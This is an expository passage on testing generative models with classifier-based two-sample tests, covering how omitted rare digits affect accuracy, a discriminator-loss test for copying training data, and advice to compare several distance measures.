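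Omitting a rare kind of image has a very small effect on the classifier's accuracy. If a generator is perfect except that it never produces barred sevens, which are 1% of the digits, even the best possible classifier has an accuracy of only 0.505. With 4,000 test images, the measured accuracy varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.008, which would hide the 0.005 difference from 0.5. If the generator omits all the sevens, the best possible accuracy is 0.55. Before using the classifier on A and B, we can check it on the held-out digits with the sevens removed, where its accuracy should get close to 0.55.

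In a related test for copying, Gulrajani and colleagues trained a new network to separate generated images from real ones and used its loss as a distance. Against unseen test images, the stored training set scored 14.7 and the GAN scored 12.9 (lower is better), so the GAN ranked ahead of the copied data. The test works because a network trained on enough samples can learn to recognise a limited collection of stored images. That may require millions of generated samples, and the scores may be biased towards GANs whose own discriminator resembles the new network.

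*Refereeing the Referees* (2024) calls for simple, interpretable tests as benchmarks for more advanced ones based on machine learning. Bischoff and colleagues recommend using several distances, because the ones they tested sometimes gave conflicting results. For a model of how long monkeys take to make decisions, the classifier-based distance showed no difference from the real data, but the sliced Wasserstein distance and maximum mean discrepancy did. For X-rays generated by a GAN, the classifier-based distance was large while the others were small.
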